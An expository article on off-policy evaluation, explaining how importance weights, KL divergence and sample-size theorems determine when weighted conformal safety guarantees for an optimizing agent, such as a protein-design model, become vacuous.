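# How far an optimizing agent can move from validated data before its statistical safety guarantee becomes vacuous

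## The problem of judging a new policy with an old policy's data

An automated agent leaves a record of the situations it met, what it did in each, and what went wrong. Off-policy evaluation is the branch of statistics and machine learning that uses such a record to estimate how a different, undeployed agent would have done. People use it when trying out the new agent would be dangerous or expensive. The estimate is good when the new agent behaves much like the old one, but it gets worse as their behavior diverges. If they differ enough, a safety guarantee based on the estimate no longer rules anything out.

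Suppose a protein engineering laboratory has a model that proposes amino-acid sequences, and cells have produced nearly every sequence it has proposed so far. The laboratory then trains a second version to aim for higher activity, but has not yet synthesized any of its proposals. Netti, Hinds and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding functional protein sequence space using high entropy generative models*, generated variants of the enzyme chorismate mutase with four statistical models and tested whether they worked in living bacteria. Among variants that differed from their closest natural relative at 20–25% of positions, 24% to 32% worked, depending on the model. At 40–45%, the share fell to between 5% and 13%, and at 60–65% to between zero and 2%. The second version's proposals may therefore fail more often, because optimizing for unusually high activity is likely to move them further from natural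 sequences.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) states the general problem. A *policy* is the rule, usually a probability distribution, by which an agent chooses an action in a given context. In the laboratory, the context might be a starting sequence and the action a proposed change to it. The *loss* measures how badly an action breaks a constraint, here on a scale from 0 to 1. In the paper's protein example, the loss is 1 if the sequence lies outside the set that cells can express, and 0 otherwise. The *risk* of a policy is its expected loss, and the *risk tolerance* α is the highest risk that the user accepts. The agent starts from a *safe reference policy*, one whose risk the user knows or accepts to be within α. This can be an earlier deployed policy or even random choice. The contexts, actions and losses recorded under the reference policy are the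 *calibration data*.

The problem is tractable because the agent can compute exactly how likely each policy is to take an action, even though it cannot predict how the world will respond. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) make the same point about proteins in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. The designer changes which sequences get proposed, but not what a given sequence does.

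### Reweighting the record

Write π₀ for the safe policy, π₁ for the new one, p(x) for the probability of context x, and ℓ(x,a) for the loss of action a in that context. The risk of the new policy is

R(π₁) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π₁(a|x) ℓ(x,a).

Now multiply and divide each term by π₀(a|x). The value stays the same, provided π₀(a|x) is above zero wherever π₁(a|x) is:

R(π₁) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π₀(a|x) w(x,a) ℓ(x,a), where w(x,a) = π₁(a|x) / π₀(a|x).

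The right-hand side is an average over what the *old* policy does, so the agent can estimate the new policy's risk from n recorded observations as the mean of wᵢℓᵢ. The factor w, called the *likelihood ratio* or importance weight, is larger for observations that the new policy would produce more often than the old one. Many methods divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which introduces a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

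A world with one context and three actions shows the arithmetic.

| Action | Probability under π₀ | Probability under π₁ | Weight w | Chance of failure | Share of old risk | Share of new risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.200 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | | 0.051 | 0.234 |

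With a tolerance of 0.10, the old policy passes and the new one fails badly, and we can estimate this without running the new one. But the estimate depends heavily on a few records. A thousand old records contain about 800 of action A, 150 of B and 50 of C. After weighting, the 50 records of C carry half the total weight, and each failure among them raises the estimated risk by one percentage point. The standard error is about 0.045, compared with 0.013 for a thousand records from the new policy itself.

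### Measures of how far the new policy has moved

Four quantities describe the shift, all of them built from w.

The *ratio bound* β is the largest value of w, which is 10 in the example. It is a worst-case measure because no old observation can count for more than β, and no kind of failure can become more than β times as frequent. It can also be used to limit how far the new policy moves from the old one, as in Prinster and colleagues' method, conformal policy control, which caps the ratio at a chosen β.

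The *KL divergence* is the average of ln w under the new policy, measured in nats. It shows, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to take the actions the new policy typically takes. In the example it is 1.08. Because of the logarithm, a few enormous ratios barely affect it if the new policy seldom takes those actions.

K² is the average of w² under the old policy, 5.65 in the example. It measures how unevenly the weights fall on the old records, and hence how noisy the reweighted average can be. It equals both the average of w under the new policy and one plus the chi-squared divergence, another standard distance between distributions. When the two policies are identical, K² is 1. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) treats this second moment, written ρ, as central to how many samples reweighting needs.

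The *effective sample size* is the number of direct draws from the new distribution that would give an estimate as precise as the reweighted one. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, explain this idea and trace it to a 1992 report by Kong. Practitioners compute it as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Since the weights average about 1 and their squares about K², this is roughly n/K², as *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows. In the three-action world, 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 177.

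These measures come in a fixed order. K² is an average of w and so cannot exceed β, and the average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, so

KL ≤ ln K² ≤ ln β.

A cap on the ratio therefore limits everything else, as Prinster and colleagues point out, but it can be far too pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the old data and 1% of the new. The ratio in that subgroup is about 21, so scaling by β reduces 1,000 records to the equivalent of 48. K² is only 1.2, so scaling by K² instead leaves the equivalent of more than 800.

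A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small K². Suppose a new policy gives 1% probability to an action the old policy took once in a million times, and otherwise copies the old policy. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but the probability ratio for that action is 10,000 and K² is about 101. At that K², 1,000 records from the old policy are about as informative as ten from the new one.

The effective sample size can also be misleading. Elvira and colleagues object that the usual formula ignores the loss, so the same weights can work well for one loss and very badly for another. In the three-action world, failures occur where the weights are largest, and Kong's original definition gives the 1,000 records an effective sample size of about 130, compared with 177 from the usual formula. In the one-in-a-million case, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly not contain the rare action. Every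 observed weight is then the same, and the formula gives its maximum value of 1,000.

### Keeping the best of k proposals

A simple agent illustrates how these quantities grow with optimization. It draws k proposals from the safe policy, scores each one, and acts on the one with the highest score. Its only parameter is k, and it can only take actions that the safe policy could have taken. Developers of language models call this best-of-n sampling, but we use k here because n already stands for the number of calibration points. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, describe it as a popular and effective way to steer a model towards a reward, and note that the developers of Llama 2 used its outputs as training targets.

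The shift has an exact form. Give each proposal a rank u between 0 and 1, the fraction of the safe policy's proposals that score below it. If scores are continuous and never tie, u is uniform under the safe policy. The best of k proposals ranks below u only if all k of them do, which happens with probability uᵏ. The density of the winner's rank is the derivative, kuᵏ⁻¹, while the density under the safe policy is 1. So w(u) = kuᵏ⁻¹, and the rest follows:

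- β = k, the value of w at the very top, where u = 1.
- K² = ∫₀¹ k²u²ᵏ⁻² du = k²/(2k−1).
- KL = ln k + (k−1) × (average of ln u for the winner) = ln k − (k−1)/k, since that average is −1/k.

| k (= β) | K² | KL, in nats | Effective observations out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.19 | 750 |
| 4 | 2.29 | 0.64 | 438 |
| 16 | 8.26 | 1.84 | 121 |
| 64 | 32.3 | 3.17 | 31 |
| 256 | 128 | 4.55 | 8 |

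When k is large, K² is close to k/2, so each doubling of k halves the effective sample size but adds only about 0.69 nats to the KL divergence. At k = 16, half of the agent's actions come from the top 4% of the safe policy's proposals, so about 42 of 1,000 records carry half the weight.

The risk depends on what the score measures, although none of these numbers do. If the score has nothing to do with the loss, best-of-16 is exactly as risky as the safe policy. If failures always score highest, as might happen when the scoring model overrates sequences unlike any it has seen, the agent fails whenever at least one of its 16 proposals is a failure. With a safe policy that fails 1% of the time, that happens with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, which is close to the ceiling of β times the old risk. A score that penalizes failures would push the risk below 1%. The distance is the same in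 all three cases, so the agent needs the recorded losses to tell them apart.

The KL formula can overstate the shift when ties occur. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the formula is exact for continuous scores that identify each output uniquely, and that the KL and chi-squared formulas are upper bounds in more general settings. Beirami and colleagues give the extreme case of a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69) but the formula grows without limit as k increases. They also show that the formula overshoots by at most 2k(k−1) times the probability of the most likely output. For k = 16 that factor is 480, so the possible error is negligible for long sequences where each output is extremely improbable, but the bound is useless for yes-or-no answers. Overstating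 the shift is an error on the cautious side.

### Guarantees on average and guarantees for the sample in hand

A common way to turn a risk estimate into a guarantee is *conformal calibration*, which uses held-out data to set a threshold so that a stated error rate holds without a model of the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the standard version for predictions, which returns a set of plausible answers that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. That probability is taken over the random draw of both the calibration data and the new case.

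This detail separates two kinds of promise. The deployed policy depends on which calibration data happened to come in, so its risk is itself a random quantity. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, write the two promises side by side:

- A *marginal guarantee* bounds the average over calibration samples: E[risk] ≤ α.
- A *high-probability guarantee* holds for the sample actually drawn, except with probability δ: P(risk > α) ≤ δ.

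If a hundred laboratories each collect their own calibration data and deploy the policy it supports, with α = 0.05, a marginal guarantee allows ninety of them to have policies that never fail and ten to have policies that fail half the time. A high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.05 means that about five laboratories at most should have failure rates above 0.05, but it doesn't limit how far above.

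Pournaderi notes that with continuous scores and a large calibration set, standard conformal prediction misses its target for about half of the calibration sets that could be drawn, even when there is no shift. The remedy is to lower the target error rate by a safety margin. With 1,000 observations and δ = 0.05, the simplest bound gives a margin of 0.039, so a user who wants an error rate of 0.05 must aim for 0.011.

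Prinster and colleagues defend their method's marginal guarantee as the natural one for deciding whether a policy is fit for a whole population. Guo and colleagues answer that it need not hold for a particular calibration set, because the risk can vary greatly between sets. Which of them is right depends on how often the user deploys. A user who recalibrates on fresh data many times gets something close to the average risk, but one who deploys once relies on a single calibration set. In that case, a guarantee that holds with high probability over calibration sets seems the better fit for a high-stakes system.

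Either kind of guarantee can become *vacuous*, meaning formally valid but uninformative. Fannjiang and colleagues saw this happen to a marginal guarantee when they designed shell proteins for a virus used in gene therapy. Their prediction sets contained the true value about 90% of the time at every strength of optimization, as guaranteed. Almost none of the sets were infinite at moderate strengths, but more than 17% were at the strongest, and an infinite set contains the true value only because it excludes nothing. When the guarantee concerns a policy's risk, the corresponding failure is that no changed policy passes the test. The agent then returns to the safe policy, which keeps the risk under control, but the agent learns nothing about how far it can move. A high-probability guarantee becomes vacuous in the same way once the safety margin reaches α, because even a policy with no observed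 losses then fails the test. An upper bound on risk of 1 or more is also vacuous, since no loss exceeds 1.

### What reweighting assumes

The identity corrects for one thing only, the change in how the agent distributes its actions. Everything else must stay as it was. (It also takes the new policy as given. If the agent picks that policy by looking at the same calibration data, the estimates for the winner tend to be too low.)

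The same action in the same context must still have the same probability of each outcome. If the laboratory switches to a different host cell, the old failure rates no longer apply, and no choice of weights can correct them. The contexts must also come from the same distribution. An agent that answers medical questions may get harder ones once its users learn that it is good, and Prinster and colleagues concede that their guarantee then needs recalibration or some slack. The weights depend only on the policies, so neither change shows up in them, and someone has to monitor for both separately.

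The remaining condition is coverage, which means that the old policy must sometimes have taken every action that the new one takes. Statisticians call this absolute continuity, and Agapiou and colleagues link the breakdown of reweighting to its absence. Best-of-k sampling always meets this condition, but an optimizer that writes its own proposals may not. Suppose that the new policy in the three-action world moves a tenth of its probability to a fourth action, D, that the old policy never took. The sum over old records leaves D out, so the estimate counts its loss as zero. The only sign of the omission is that the weights now average 0.9 instead of 1. More data from the old policy will not help. The cautious course is to assign D the maximum loss of 1, which adds 0.1 to the bound and uses up the whole tolerance of 0.10 before any recorded failures are counted.

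## Theorems on how many samples a given shift requires

K² and the KL divergence can differ enormously for the same two policies, as the one-in-a-million action showed. In *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show that an agent needs about exp(KL) old records, and that this many is enough, provided that ln w usually stays close to its average when the new policy chooses the actions. (Importance sampling is the statisticians' name for reweighting.)

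### The exponential of the KL divergence

That average is the KL divergence itself, written L below. Let R̂ be the mean of wᵢℓᵢ over n old records, with losses between 0 and 1, and let P₁ be a probability under the new policy. The sufficient half of the theorem says that if n = exp(L + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

E|R̂ − R(π₁)| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2√P₁(ln w > L + t/2).

The necessary half concerns a loss that always equals 1, so that the true risk is 1 and R̂ is just the average weight. If n = exp(L − t), then for any ε between 0 and 1

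P(R̂ ≥ 1 − ε) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P₁(ln w ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − ε).

When t is large compared with the usual spread of ln w, both right-hand sides are close to zero. The estimate is then accurate with exp(L + t) records and almost certainly far too low with exp(L − t).

Both proofs split the actions at some weight a. The proof of sufficiency sets a = exp(L + t/2) and ignores every action with a larger weight. This loses little because the new policy rarely takes such actions. The remaining weights are at most a and average at most 1, so the variance of their mean is at most a/n = e^(−t/2).

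The necessary half uses the threshold a = exp(L − t/2). Weights average 1 under the old policy, so at most a fraction 1/a of its actions have a weight above a. The chance that n records include even one such action is at most n/a, which is again e^(−t/2). But nearly all of the new policy's actions have a weight above a, so the old records probably contain no example of what the new policy usually does.

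Dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't help. Suppose the harmful actions are exactly those with ln w above L − t/2, so the new policy fails almost every time. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the self-normalized estimate of the risk from exp(L − t) records is exactly zero with probability at least 1 − e^(−t/2). With about 400 times fewer records than exp(L) (t = 6), this happens at least 95% of the time.

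The change is sharp on a logarithmic scale when an agent makes many independent decisions. With T decisions, ln w is a sum of T terms, so its average grows in proportion to T but its spread grows only in proportion to √T. As T increases, the change from inaccurate to accurate estimates therefore takes up a shrinking fraction of the range of ln n, although the number of records can still increase by a factor of thousands over that change.

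### A hundred two-way choices

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the theorem with 100 independent trials whose success probability moves from 0.5 to 0.7. Picture an agent that makes 100 choices per episode between a cautious and a bold option, and becomes bolder. An episode with x bold choices has weight 1.4ˣ × 0.6¹⁰⁰⁻ˣ, and

- L = 100 × (0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6) ≈ 8.2, so exp(L) ≈ 3,700;
- K² = (0.7²/0.5 + 0.3²/0.5)¹⁰⁰ = 1.16¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.8 million.

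People usually choose a sample size large enough to make the variance of the estimate small. The variance of the average weight is (K² − 1)/n, so this criterion requires at least roughly K² records, about 750 times as many as exp(L).

Most of K² comes from episodes with around 84 bold choices. The new policy makes that many or more in about one episode in a thousand, so these episodes can hardly affect the average of a loss between 0 and 1. The old policy does so less than once in 700 billion episodes, so no realistic record would contain such an episode, but the weights of these episodes are so large that they still dominate the variance.

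Even so, 3,700 records would be a poor basis for deploying the new policy. The standard deviation of ln w is 3.9, a factor of about 49 in w, so the "sharp" cut-off stretches from roughly 80 records to 180,000. Suppose the harmful episodes are those with 70 or more bold choices. They make up 55% of the new policy's episodes but only one in 25,000 of the old policy's. There is an 86% chance that 3,700 records from the old policy contain no harmful episodes, in which case the estimated risk would be zero although the true risk is 0.55.

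The error bound is also loose at this scale. With 600 million records, it allows an average error of about 0.5, whereas K² limits the standard error to 0.07. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they wanted only to locate the threshold and did not try to find the best bounds. So exp(KL) is best read as roughly the sample size at which reweighting starts to work, and certificates with a stated failure probability need other theorems.

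The two criteria are sometimes similar. For the best-of-k agent, exp(KL) is close to k/e and K² is close to k/2, because the spread of ln w never exceeds one nat for any k. The criteria differ more when ln w varies widely, as it does over long sequences of choices.

### Which losses need which criterion

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives lower limits on the sample size without assuming that ln w stays near its average. When an agent reweights n records, the reweighted sample differs most from the unweighted one if a single record carries all the weight. The KL divergence between the two samples is then ln n, and the chi-squared divergence is n − 1. If the two policies are further apart than that, n records can't reproduce the difference between them.

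The theorem allows a small tolerance for error. If the sample size n is below roughly exp(KL), then with probability at least one half, either the sum of the weights is too large or the sample estimate of the average of ln w is inaccurate. If n is below roughly K², the corresponding failure is in the average of w itself.

Which criterion applies depends partly on the class of functions whose averages the sample must estimate accurately. Sanz-Alonso concludes that when K² is finite, about K² records are necessary for accuracy over all functions whose squares have a finite average under the old policy. That class includes w, which can be extremely large on actions that almost never happen. When K² is infinite but the KL divergence is finite, about exp(KL) records are necessary for accuracy over the functions φ for which φ ln φ has a finite average.

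A loss between 0 and 1 stays bounded however large the weight w becomes. K² records are enough to control the mean squared error of an estimate of such a loss, but the estimate can be accurate nearly all the time with far fewer. If the loss were measured in money and grew as fast as the weights, the K² requirement would be the relevant one.

In Sanz-Alonso's example with normal distributions, if the new policy has the same mean as the old one but twice the variance, K² is infinite, and no sample size makes the estimate's variance finite. But the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, and exp(KL) is 1.2. A user who relied on the estimate's variance would give up on a comparison that is easy for any bounded loss.

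### Rare and severe harms

An absolute error of 0.01 is fine when the tolerance is 0.05, but useless when a harm is so severe that a frequency of one in 10,000 matters, since an estimate of zero would also be within 0.01 of the truth. For such harms, the agent needs a small relative error, meaning a ratio of estimated to true probability close to 1.

For this purpose Chatterjee and Diaconis prove another version of their theorem. Let A be the harmful event and P₁(A) its probability under the new policy. The required sample is about exp(L_A), where L_A is the KL divergence from the old policy to the new policy *conditioned on A*, that is, to the distribution of what the new policy does on the occasions when the harm occurs. Writing out the definition gives

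exp(L_A) = exp(average of ln w when A occurs) / P₁(A).

If every harmful action has the same weight, the right-hand side equals 1/P₀(A), where P₀(A) is the probability of the harm under the old policy. It is larger if the weights vary. So the old policy must have caused the harm at least about once before anyone can estimate from its record how often the new policy will.

If the old policy causes a harm once in a million actions and the new policy causes it once in 10,000, then 10,000 trials of the new policy would produce one case on average, but reweighting needs about a million records from the old policy. A safer old policy requires more records, which makes it harder for an agent to learn about catastrophic risks from a good safety record.

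The theorem looks much more encouraging in its usual setting, where the analyst chooses the sampling distribution. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, simulated a noisy system by sampling around the most likely way for a rare event to happen, then reweighting the results to correct for the change in distribution. As they reduced the noise from 1 to 0.01, the event's probability fell from about one in 800 to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. By their formula, the standard version of the method needs only about ten times as many samples over that range to keep the same relative error. They derived the same growth rate from the variance and from the KL criterion. An agent could similarly seek out failures in a simulator, but a record of safe behavior comes from a distribution that avoids them.

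### Long sequences of actions

When an agent takes a sequence of actions, the weight of the whole sequence is the product of the weights at each step. Each step therefore adds to the KL divergence and multiplies the number of samples required. A single choice between the cautious and the bold option has a KL divergence of only 0.082 nats, which multiplies the number of samples required by 1.086. The table shows the effect of repeating that choice.

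| Steps | KL, in nats | Spread of ln w, in nats | exp(KL) | K² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 61 | 1,700 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 3,700 | 2.8 million |
| 200 | 16.5 | 5.5 | 14 million | 8 × 10¹² |
| 1,000 | 82 | 12 | 5 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁶⁴ |

The spread falls from more than 100% of the KL divergence at 10 steps to 15% at 1,000, so the cut-off becomes sharper.

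Weather forecasters met this problem with *particle filters*, which keep many simulated states of the atmosphere and weight each one by how well it fits the latest measurements. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, simulated states with 10, 50 and 100 variables, using samples of 316, about 17,700 and 100,000 states respectively. Despite the larger samples, the largest weight moved towards 1 as variables were added, so one state came to dominate the sample. Measurement errors with much heavier tails slowed this collapse but did not prevent it. They attribute the collapse to the forecast and the updated distribution barely overlapping in high dimensions.

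*Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) gives a simple example with 200 independent variables in which the filter needs at least 10¹¹ simulated states. It also finds that this number grows exponentially with the variance of the log-likelihood (here ln w up to a constant), not with the number of variables as such. This fits the KL criterion. If ln w is normally distributed with variance s², the KL divergence is s²/2 and K² is exp(s²), the square of exp(KL).

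Having many variables is therefore harmless if most of them hardly affect the weights. Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008), in *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*, prove this for normal distributions. Their effective dimension adds up how much each observed quantity varies relative to the measurement noise. If that total stays bounded, the weights do not collapse, even as the number of variables goes to infinity. For an agent, this suggests that evaluating a policy that changes its behavior at ten steps out of 1,000 takes roughly as many samples as evaluating one that changes it at every step of a ten-step task.

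In reinforcement learning this difficulty is called the *curse of horizon*, a term from *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018). *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the standard bound. If no single step has a likelihood ratio above C, the error after T steps is at most of order √(Cᵀ/n), times factors for the size of the reward and the confidence level. Jiang and Xie note that Cᵀ stays moderate only if C − 1 is of order 1/T. Over 1,000 steps, a ratio of 1.001 per step compounds to 2.7 and a ratio of 1.01 to about 21,000.

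An estimate that is correct on average can still be close to zero nearly every time. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove that the weight of a typical old episode shrinks like e^(−cT), where c is the average KL divergence per step with the roles of the two policies reversed, and that the variance grows at least exponentially in T. In the 100-choice example, an old episode with 50 bold choices has a weight of 0.00016, while one with 70 has a weight of about 3,700.

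### When the state of the world cuts the sequence short

The curse of horizon comes from weighting whole sequences, and some problems can be solved without doing that. Jiang and Xie describe a problem with one state and two actions, where the old policy picks at random and the new one always picks the same action. Only one in 2ᵀ of the old policy's T-step sequences matches the new policy throughout. But the state is the same at every step, so an analyst can use the outcome of every step where the old policy took that action.

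The general method weights each step by how often each policy visits that state and takes that action. This works if the process is Markov, meaning that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Liu, Tang and colleagues give the example of a ring of states where one policy moves mostly clockwise and the other mostly counterclockwise. Both visit every state equally often, so each step's weight is a single ratio, however long the sequence. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that the variance grows no faster than T² if the visiting ratios are known exactly and stay bounded. They also construct two-step problems where this weighting is slightly worse than weighting whole sequences, so the advantage is certain only over long horizons.

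*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) uses visiting ratios to evaluate agents and warns that the weights are still large where the new policy often visits states that the old one rarely reached. The analyst must also estimate the ratios, because nobody knows exactly how the environment responds. Without the Markov property, the best achievable variance generally grows exponentially with the horizon, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

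This approach helps little with text generation. A language model's state is everything written so far, so two long answers that diverge almost never reach the same state again. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that the ratio for a whole answer is a product over its tokens. Small discrepancies per token can make that ratio span several orders of magnitude over a long run of agent actions.

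### Optimizing a reward with a KL penalty

A common way to restrain an optimizer is to charge it for moving. The new policy maximizes its average reward minus λ times its KL divergence from the old policy. In a single context, with r(a) for the reward of action a and η = 1/λ, the solution is

π₁(a) = π₀(a) e^(ηr(a)) / Z(η), where Z(η) = Σₐ π₀(a) e^(ηr(a)).

This holds because, for any policy π, the objective equals λ ln Z(η) minus λ times the KL divergence of π from π₁, which is largest when π is π₁. Statisticians call π₁ an *exponential tilt* of π₀. Its weights are w = e^(ηr)/Z(η), so ln w is the reward, rescaled and shifted.

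Chatterjee and Diaconis give a formula for such families. Let F(η) = ln Z(η). Its first derivative is the average reward under the new policy and its second derivative is the variance of that reward. Then

L = ηF′(η) − F(η), and the spread of ln w is σ = η√F″(η).

The cut-off is exp(L), to within a few multiples of σ in the exponent. For the variance criterion, the formula is ln K² = F(2η) − 2F(η).

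Suppose rewards under the old policy are normally distributed with standard deviation s. Tilting then raises the average reward by ηs² and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If the gain is g standard deviations, the formulas give L = g²/2, σ = g and K² = exp(g²).

| Gain g | KL, in nats | exp(KL) | K² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 90 | 8,100 |
| 4 | 8 | 3,000 | 8.9 million |
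| 5 | 12.5 | 270,000 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

Halving the penalty λ doubles the gain, but it also quadruples the KL divergence and so raises exp(KL) to its fourth power. Since reweighting needs about exp(KL) records, n records are enough for a gain of up to about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, which is 3.7 for a thousand records and 5.3 for a million. For large n, this is also roughly the highest reward expected among n draws from the old policy, so reweighting stops being reliable at about the point where the new policy's average reward matches the best reward in the old record.

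The shape of the reward matters as much as the penalty. With a pass-or-fail reward that the old policy earns 1% of the time, even an unpenalized optimizer can at most pass every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 100 and no weight exceeds 100.

Rewards with a heavier upper tail than the normal are more dangerous. If they follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, K² is infinite for every λ of 2 or less, and the tilted policy does not exist at λ = 1 or below because Z is infinite. At λ = 1.1 the KL divergence is 7.6 nats, so exp(KL) would suggest about 2,000 records. But the spread of ln w is 10 nats, which is larger than the KL divergence, so the theorem's condition fails and exp(KL) no longer gives a cut-off for the number of records.

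## Theorems on when a weighted safety certificate becomes vacuous

Reweighting starts to give sensible estimates at about exp(KL) records, but a user who has to approve a new policy needs a bound with a stated error rate. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard method for this, *weighted conformal prediction*. Its bound is valid however far the new policy has moved, but as the shift grows, the bound eventually becomes too wide to rule out any outcome. Short calculations show where this happens.

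### Weighted conformal prediction step by step

Suppose the protein laboratory has a model that predicts how active each sequence will be. The laboratory wants a range around each prediction that contains the true activity for 95% of the sequences the new policy proposes. The loss is 1 if the activity falls outside the range and 0 otherwise, so the risk is the miss rate. Here x stands for the whole input, both context and action.

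1. For each of the n calibration sequences, compute a score Sᵢ, the gap between its predicted and measured activity.
2. Compute the likelihood ratio wᵢ of each calibration sequence and the ratio w(x) of the new one.
3. Divide every ratio by the total, W + w(x), where W is the sum over the calibration sequences. The resulting shares add up to 1.
4. Place each calibration sequence's share at its score. Place the new sequence's share at infinity, because nobody has measured its activity yet.
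5. Raise a threshold from zero until the shares at or below it add up to at least 1 − α. The range is the prediction plus or minus this threshold.

To see why this works, suppose an analyst sees all n + 1 sequences and their scores but doesn't know which sequence came from the new policy. Each sequence is the new one with probability proportional to its ratio. The new score is therefore a random draw from the weighted scores, and it exceeds their (1 − α) quantile with probability at most α. The real analyst doesn't have the new score, but replacing it with infinity never lowers the threshold, so the guarantee still holds.

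The share of weight at infinity matters most when there are few records. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gives the example of ten equally weighted records and a 90% target. Without that share, the threshold is the ninth-smallest score, which covers a new case with probability 9/11, or 82%. Including it raises the threshold to the largest score and the probability to 10/11, or 91%.

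Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They split the data at random 5,000 times and drew the test cases from a shifted distribution. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average and the weighted version covered 90.8%. The weighted version's coverage varied more from split to split. Its spread closely matched that of the ordinary method on unshifted data when the ordinary method used only as many records as the effective sample size.

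### When the prediction set becomes everything

The threshold is infinite whenever the finite scores together hold less than 1 − α of the weight, as *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states. That condition is W / (W + w(x)) < 1 − α, which rearranges to

w(x) > α/(1−α) × W.

Since the weights average 1, W is close to n. For α = 0.05, the limit is about n/19, or 53 for 1,000 records. Without any shift, every ratio is 1, so a 95% range needs at least 19 records.

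As k grows, the best-of-k agent loses finite ranges for more of its actions. Its largest ratio is k, so with 1,000 records all its actions have finite ranges up to a k of about 52. At k = 64, about 18% of its actions have ratios above 53 and so lose their finite ranges, and at k = 256 about 80% do.

Coverage stays at 95% or more throughout, but all the permitted misses can fall on the finite ranges. If a fraction f of the ranges are infinite, the guarantee only caps the miss rate among the finite ones at α/(1 − f). This cap is 6% at k = 64 and 25% at k = 256, and it reaches 100% when f is 95%, at which point the guarantee no longer limits misses among the finite ranges. In the virus-protein designs of Fannjiang and colleagues, where 17% of the sets were infinite and the target coverage was 90%, the finite sets could have missed 12% of the time without violating the guarantee.

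### A bound for the calibration set in hand

The results above concern a marginal guarantee. For a user who calibrates once, Pournaderi proved high-probability bounds in September 2026. The method sets the threshold at a stricter level, 1 − α + γ, where γ is a safety margin. It omits the share at infinity; including it could only raise the threshold.

The proof uses a single inequality. Let q be the true (1 − α) quantile of the scores under the new policy, so that a threshold of q would miss a fraction α of cases. Suppose that the threshold from the calibration data misses more than that. It must then lie below q. But by construction, the records at or below it hold at least 1 − α + γ of the weight, so the records that score below q do too:

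Σ wᵢ·1{Sᵢ < q} ≥ (1 − α + γ) Σ wᵢ.

Here 1{Sᵢ < q} is 1 if the score is below q and 0 otherwise. Moving everything to one side gives

(1/n) Σ Uᵢ ≥ 0, where Uᵢ = wᵢ(1{Sᵢ < q} − (1 − α + γ)).

By the reweighting identity, the expected value of each Uᵢ is at most −γ. The terms are independent, and each lies in an interval of length β. The threshold can therefore be bad only if the average of the n terms is at least γ above its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−2nγ²/β²). Because q is a fixed number, the proof doesn't have to consider every threshold the data might have produced or bound the sum of the weights separately.

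Setting the probability equal to δ gives the margin

γ = β √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The certificate is vacuous once γ reaches α, because the stricter level is then at least 100% and the method must return every possible outcome for every input. The marginal sets, by contrast, can be infinite for some inputs while still finite for others.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the terms. Bernstein's inequality also uses their variance, which is smaller when misses are rare, and it replaces the exponent 2nγ²/β² with

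nγ² / (2βα(1−α) + (8/3)βγ).

With α = δ = 0.05 and β = 4, Pournaderi finds that the Hoeffding margin is below α only with about 9,600 or more records, whereas the Bernstein margin is below α with about 1,100.

### The worst case

The hardest shift for a given β is one where every ratio is either 0 or β. The new policy then keeps only a subset of the old policy's behavior that had total probability 1/β, and leaves the relative probabilities within that subset unchanged. Only about n/β records have nonzero weight, and their weights are equal, so the problem becomes ordinary calibration with about that many records.

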